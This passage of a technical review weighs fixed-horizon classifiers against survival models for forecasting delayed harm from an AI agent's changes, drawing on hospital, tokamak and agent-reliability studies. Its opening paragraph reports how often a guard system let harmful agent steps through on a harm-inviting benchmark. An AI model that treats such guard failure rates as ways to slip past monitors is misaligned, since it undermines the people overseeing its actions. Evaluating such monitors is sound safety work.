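The results on the paper's own benchmark are less clear. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, 4.37% of all steps with CORA were both harmful and executed, compared with 3.58% for the AutoGLM agent without a guard. CORA's "goal achievement rate" was 79.8%, against 44.4% for the unguarded agent, but this measures only the share of steps executed. For three of the eight methods, the reported harm rate among executed steps is lower than the rate among all steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.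 On 150 harmless tasks, CORA called the Diagnostician for only 0.42% of steps.

### Classifiers and survival models at the same horizon

A hospital stay is also a bounded episode, because doctors usually know how it ended. *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 30,862 periods in which patients had a catheter in a large vein. It compared random forests that predicted bloodstream infection within seven days and were trained on different versions of the outcome. Every record was complete, so the comparison isolates the effect of using event times.

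| Forest, predicting when the catheter is first recorded | AUROC | Predicted infections per observed infection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, several-outcome and competing-risks forests | 0.735 to 0.742 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Survival forest, discharge and death censored when they occur | 0.729 | 1.44 |
| Survival forest, discharge and death censored at day 7 | 0.742 | 1.00 |

The yes-or-no forest did as well as the more complex ones and was among the fastest to tune. The standard survival forest overpredicted by 44% because it treated discharged patients as if they could still get the infection. Within seven days, 63% of catheter periods ended in discharge and 1.3% in infection. Keeping discharged patients in the risk set until day 7 removed the error. In the regression half of the project, also titled *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, logistic regression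 likewise did very well, and Cox models did noticeably worse.

Classifiers also did well in nuclear fusion research. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and a disruption is a sudden loss of control that can damage the device. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) compared alarms on data from three tokamaks, using only information available 40 milliseconds before a disruption. On every device, the best fixed-horizon classifier beat two neural survival models in both ranking and alarm quality.

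Koshizuka and Yaguchi suggest that full survival models spend much of their training on disruptions too distant to predict. But limiting a survival model's training to the horizon did not consistently help. The survival models also counted runs that ended safely as censored, while the classifiers counted them as free of disruption, which is correct because a finished run cannot disrupt. The alarm results varied widely. On one device, training the same classifier three times gave F1 scores of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61.

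In *Deep Survival Analysis from Adult and Pediatric Electrocardiograms* (2024), survival models did slightly better than Cox models built on classifiers, with C-indices 0.005 to 0.02 higher on average. The classifiers' labels marked censored patients as event-free, so part of the gap may come from biased labels. Changing the horizon also changed the classifiers' results substantially, in opposite directions on two datasets.

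There is less evidence on classifiers with censoring weights. In the insurance data described earlier, the weighted networks of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues ranked patients about as well as a Cox model at five years. The benchmark by Piller and colleagues tests a related question, which is whether ordinary prediction software can match specialised survival models once the records have been expanded into time periods. These are averages over nine datasets, two of them simulated:

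| Model | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Random survival forest | 0.691 | 0.148 |
| Boosted trees, constant hazard within each period | 0.684 | 0.148 |
| Boosted trees, discrete-time hazards | 0.682 | 0.150 |
| Classification forest, discrete-time hazards | 0.680 | 0.152 |
| Cox model with a penalty on large coefficients | 0.687 | 0.160 |
| Kaplan-Meier curve | 0.500 | 0.179 |

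Ordinary software was competitive in the benchmark, but every model tested predicts a whole survival curve. Piller and colleagues provide software for the weighted single-horizon classifier but did not include it in the benchmark. The Cox result is also hard to interpret, because on three datasets the Cox model's Brier score was identical to the Kaplan-Meier curve's. The Cox model either gave everyone the same prediction or failed and received the Kaplan-Meier score.

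### The cost of discarding timing and partial follow-up

A yes-or-no label for harm within 90 days doesn't distinguish harm on day 2 from harm on day 88. Ignoring the dates loses little accuracy when harm is rare and follow-up is complete. If the hazard is constant, using the exact dates reduces the variance of the estimated risk by only 0.4% when the 90-day risk is 20%, but by about 35% when the risk is 90%.

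Timing can matter more when a model makes repeated predictions as warning signs build up. Koshizuka and Yaguchi replaced the yes-or-no label with one that falls gradually from 1 to 0 the further away the disruption is, a technique from *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (2022). On one tokamak, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.819 with gradual labels, compared with 0.686 with a sharp cut-off at the near end of the gradual range and 0.734 with one at the far end. Gradual labels also improved alarm quality on all three devices. However, a model trained on gradual labels no longer outputs the probability of an event within a fixed horizon, and the company would need complete follow-up to the far end of the range.

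A fixed-horizon classifier can lose data when follow-up is incomplete. In *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026), the survival models used all 299 patients, while the 180-day classifier had to leave out those whose status at 180 days was unknown.

Suppose the company has followed 100 of 1,000 actions for 90 days and the other 900 for only 45. If the true 90-day risk is 20% and the hazard is constant, the standard error of the estimated risk depends on the method:

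- 4.0 percentage points using only the 100 complete records
- 3.0 points with censoring weights
- 1.7 points with a survival model that assumes a constant hazard

The last improvement comes from assuming that days 46 to 90 resemble days 1 to 45. The Kaplan-Meier estimate makes no such assumption and is no more precise than weighting here. A survival model is therefore most useful when many records are unfinished and the company has good reason to believe the model's assumptions about later risk.

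### When 30-day and 90-day classifiers disagree

If the company trains separate classifiers for 30 and 90 days, their predictions may contradict each other, for example by giving the same change a 6% risk of causing harm by day 30 but only 4% by day 90. This can happen because of chance differences in training or differences in the data. If the company deployed a more dangerous agent 60 days ago, the 30-day classifier's training data includes some of that agent's changes, while the 90-day classifier's training data includes only changes by the older, safer agent.

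One remedy is to train the second classifier on a different question. Among changes that were harmless for 30 days, it predicts the probability $q$ of harm on days 31 to 90. The 90-day risk is then

$$F(90)=F(30)+\bigl(1-F(30)\bigr)\,q,$$

which can never be below the 30-day risk. With $F(30)=6\%$ and $q=3\%$, it is 8.8%. This is a discrete-time hazard model with two periods. It prevents contradictions, but $q$ still comes from the older agent.

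Multi-task logistic regression also keeps predictions consistent across horizons by fitting all periods together, though Piller and colleagues note that it does not work with standard yes-or-no classifiers. Another option is to constrain the predictions so that they never fall as the horizon grows. Albu and colleagues expect that building classifiers for all seven days would probably remove their speed advantage, so a company that needs several horizons may as well use a survival model.

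### Stretching a 30-day risk to a year

A classifier gives no information about risk after its horizon. Suppose it correctly predicts a 30-day risk of 2%, and a manager asks about the next 365 days. The answer depends on how the hazard changes. With a Weibull curve of shape $k$, the risk by day $t$ is

$$F(t)=1-0.98^{(t/30)^k}.$$

| Hazard | Risk by day 10 | By day 30 | By day 90 | By day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
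| Falling ($k=0.7$) | 0.9% | 2% | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Constant ($k=1$) | 0.7% | 2% | 5.9% | 21.8% |
| Rising ($k=1.3$) | 0.5% | 2% | 8.1% | 40.6% |

All three curves match the classifier at day 30. In a small dataset, exact dates of harm within the 30 days would help little. For example, among 1,000 changes with 20 harms, the curves predict about nine, seven and five harms in the first ten days, and chance could produce differences of that size. None of the curves would predict a fault that appears only in an annual tax report.

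### Ord and Hamilton on agents' hazards

Researchers have disagreed about the same choice of curve for AI agents' failures on tasks. Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters below 1 for every AI model. This result led Ord to abandon the constant hazard mentioned in the first section. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, his paper on the change, puts the typical shape at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

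Extrapolation remains a problem even after replacing the constant hazard. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the two differ greatly for very short tasks. Under the Weibull curve, the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time is a twentieth as long as under the log-logistic curve. Ord concludes that reliability at this level is deeply uncertain.

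As the first section explained, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same falling pattern. When Zhao simulated such a mixture with a constant hazard within every task, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53. Zhao's test uses repeated runs to tell the two explanations apart. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. If the hazard rises within a task, the chance that both runs succeed matches that of one run of a task shorter than two hours.

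In METR's later data, this comparison suggested a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a long task begins like a short one, which cannot be tested with these data.

The company can extrapolate the average risk of a fixed mix of changes without knowing why the hazard falls. To predict the risk of an individual change, it needs to know the reason, because that change's own hazard may stay constant while the average falls.

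However, an agent can fail at its task without doing any harm, or complete it and leave a fault that causes an outage a month later. Ord and Hamilton also measured time in human working minutes, so the company should not use a shape of 0.6 to extrapolate its incident risk.

### Choosing between a classifier and a survival model

The company can choose a model in five steps:

1. Write down the decision and its horizon. If it needs several horizons or the likely date of harm, use a survival model.
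2. If harm is visible at once or by the end of a short episode, label every completed case and train a classifier.
3. If harm takes longer to appear, select past actions by merge date. Use a classifier if enough of them have complete follow-up, include harms and come from the current agent or one with a similar early harm rate.
4. If many records are unfinished, train both a weighted classifier and a discrete-time survival model. Compare their Brier scores and average predictions at the horizon on later actions, and keep the classifier if it does about as well.
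5. If no action by the current agent has reached the horizon and its early harm rate differs from the old agent's, shorten the horizon or use a survival model and state what it assumes about later risk.
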